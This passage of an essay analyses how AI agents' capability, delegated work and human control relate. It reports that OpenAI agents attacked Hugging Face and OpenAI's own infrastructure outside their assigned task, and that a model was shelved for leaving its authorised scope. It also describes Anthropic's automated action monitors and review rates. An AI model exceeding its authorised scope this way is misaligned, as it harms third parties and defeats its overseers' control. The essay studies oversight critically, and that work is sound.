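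OpenAI had assigned these agents to find and exploit weaknesses, but it had not given them Hugging Face as a target. The agents therefore breached the conditions attached to the task. A description that recorded only "cybersecurity testing" would have been the same before and after the attack.

The incident also shows a limit of Bradshaw and colleagues' formula, in which an agent can achieve only those actions that are possible, performable and permitted. The formula works if a hospital robot obeys its policies or a locked door stops it. In July the prohibited actions were possible and performable, and the prohibition did not prevent them. A rule keeps the task set separate from capability only if the agent follows it or something enforces it. Less skilled agents might have tried the same thing and failed, in which case few people outside the company would have heard about it.

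A similar problem affected OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in late September 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release after the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These two cases show that capable agents can exceed their assignments, but not how often they do, or whether they do so more often than weaker agents did when given the same opportunity. Companies run huge numbers of tests, and a serious incident attracts more attention than a thousand uneventful sessions.

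### Tightening control after the fact

OpenAI responded first by restricting where its agents could act. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that ran the isolated environments used for training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. It also extended its monitoring and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Some other research continued under stronger controls. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the work with models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced at the time, went into testing the new safety and security measures.

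Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra withheld the model from everyone outside the company, so customers could not give it any tasks. This did not make the model less capable, whereas a pause in training can delay an increase in capability. A decision about release also does not settle what a company may do with a model internally.

A company can monitor its agents while they keep working, but with tens of thousands of agents, most of the monitoring is automatic. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that a monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out. The monitor examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

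A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for more automated review and passed about 50 to people. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts in every thousand were flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People in this process therefore saw roughly one transcript in every one or two million. Engineers who supervise their own agents see more, so this is not the only human check.

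The blocking rate may be low because the agents seldom attempted anything harmful, or because the monitor missed many harmful actions. To find out which, someone would have to plant harmful actions among the ordinary ones and count how many the monitor stopped. The figures show that Anthropic has formal control over every action, with a machine exercising most of it, but without such a test they are much weaker evidence of effective control.

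Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that their access to internal processes, systems and data will be comparable to that of employees. They could check the ratings behind the index as well as the monitoring.

### Cause or common trend?

Capability, latitude and delegated work all increased, but that alone does not show that any of them caused another. Sales of coding agents and the number of people who know how to use them also rose in the same period, and any two quantities that are both growing will be correlated. The published measures cover different agents at different times, so they can't be properly correlated.

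| Dimension | Measure | Period | Change | Agents covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 50% time horizon | Models released from early 2025 to February 2026 | 1 hour to about 12 hours | Leading models, tested without human help |
| Control | Length of the longest uninterrupted stretches | October 2025 to January 2026 | Under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes | Claude Code, all interactive use |
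| Task set | Share of AI research that Claude leads | February to August 2026 | Under 1% to 26% | Claude, inside Anthropic |

The control figures end before the task figures begin, so this table can't show whether users started supervising much more closely in the spring of 2026.

A company could test whether greater capability causes people to reduce their control by giving some of its programmers a new model and others the old one, without telling them which they had. If the programmers with the better model approved fewer actions by hand on similar tasks, capability would have caused the reduction. If both groups moved towards automatic approval at the same rate, habit or a better interface would be a more likely explanation. The smooth growth in Claude Code's longest stretches of work somewhat favours habit and product changes, though Anthropic plotted it as a seven-day average, which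 would blur a sudden jump.

OpenAI's restrictions in August 2026 came closer to such a test, although nobody planned them as one. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities. The company then required researchers to run the model only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power they allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while their allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that the other models started with nearly three times as much computing power as Astra's class, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

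New evidence about Astra's capability led OpenAI to tighten control over it, although the capability itself had not changed that week. The tighter control then shifted work to other models. This is one episode at one company, and researchers may have moved some work for unrelated reasons, but OpenAI's staff described finding other uses for the computing power they could no longer use for Astra. Anyone who restricts a single model to reduce risk has to consider what its users will run instead.

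This is the opposite of the trend in the Claude Code data, where people loosened control of an agent as they got used to it. A programmer has to correct a better agent less often, so checking it is less useful. A safety team, though, has to consider what the agent could do if it strayed from its assigned task, and a better agent could do more damage. So greater capability may loosen human control in some cases and tighten it in others, even within one company.

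Delegation also puts pressure on human control. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts dominate. Suppose a project's time is split equally between writing code and reviewing it. If an agent writes ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long as before, and review takes up about 91% of that time. Even if the agent wrote code instantly, the project would be only twice as fast. To go faster, the company would have to speed up review, hand it to a machine or do less of it. Managers would find these changes harder to resist than when code was slow to write.

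AI research is unusual among delegated tasks because it can make the agents themselves more capable, and more capable agents can take on more tasks. The strongest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after METR had extensive access to the company. Its main finding, as summarised by AP (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

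*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, reports METR's estimate that progress is roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. It also reports METR's view that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The estimate depends on which models are included. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, but the acceleration is clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are added.

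That attribution is a causal claim that outsiders can't fully check. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its general conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence for them. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.
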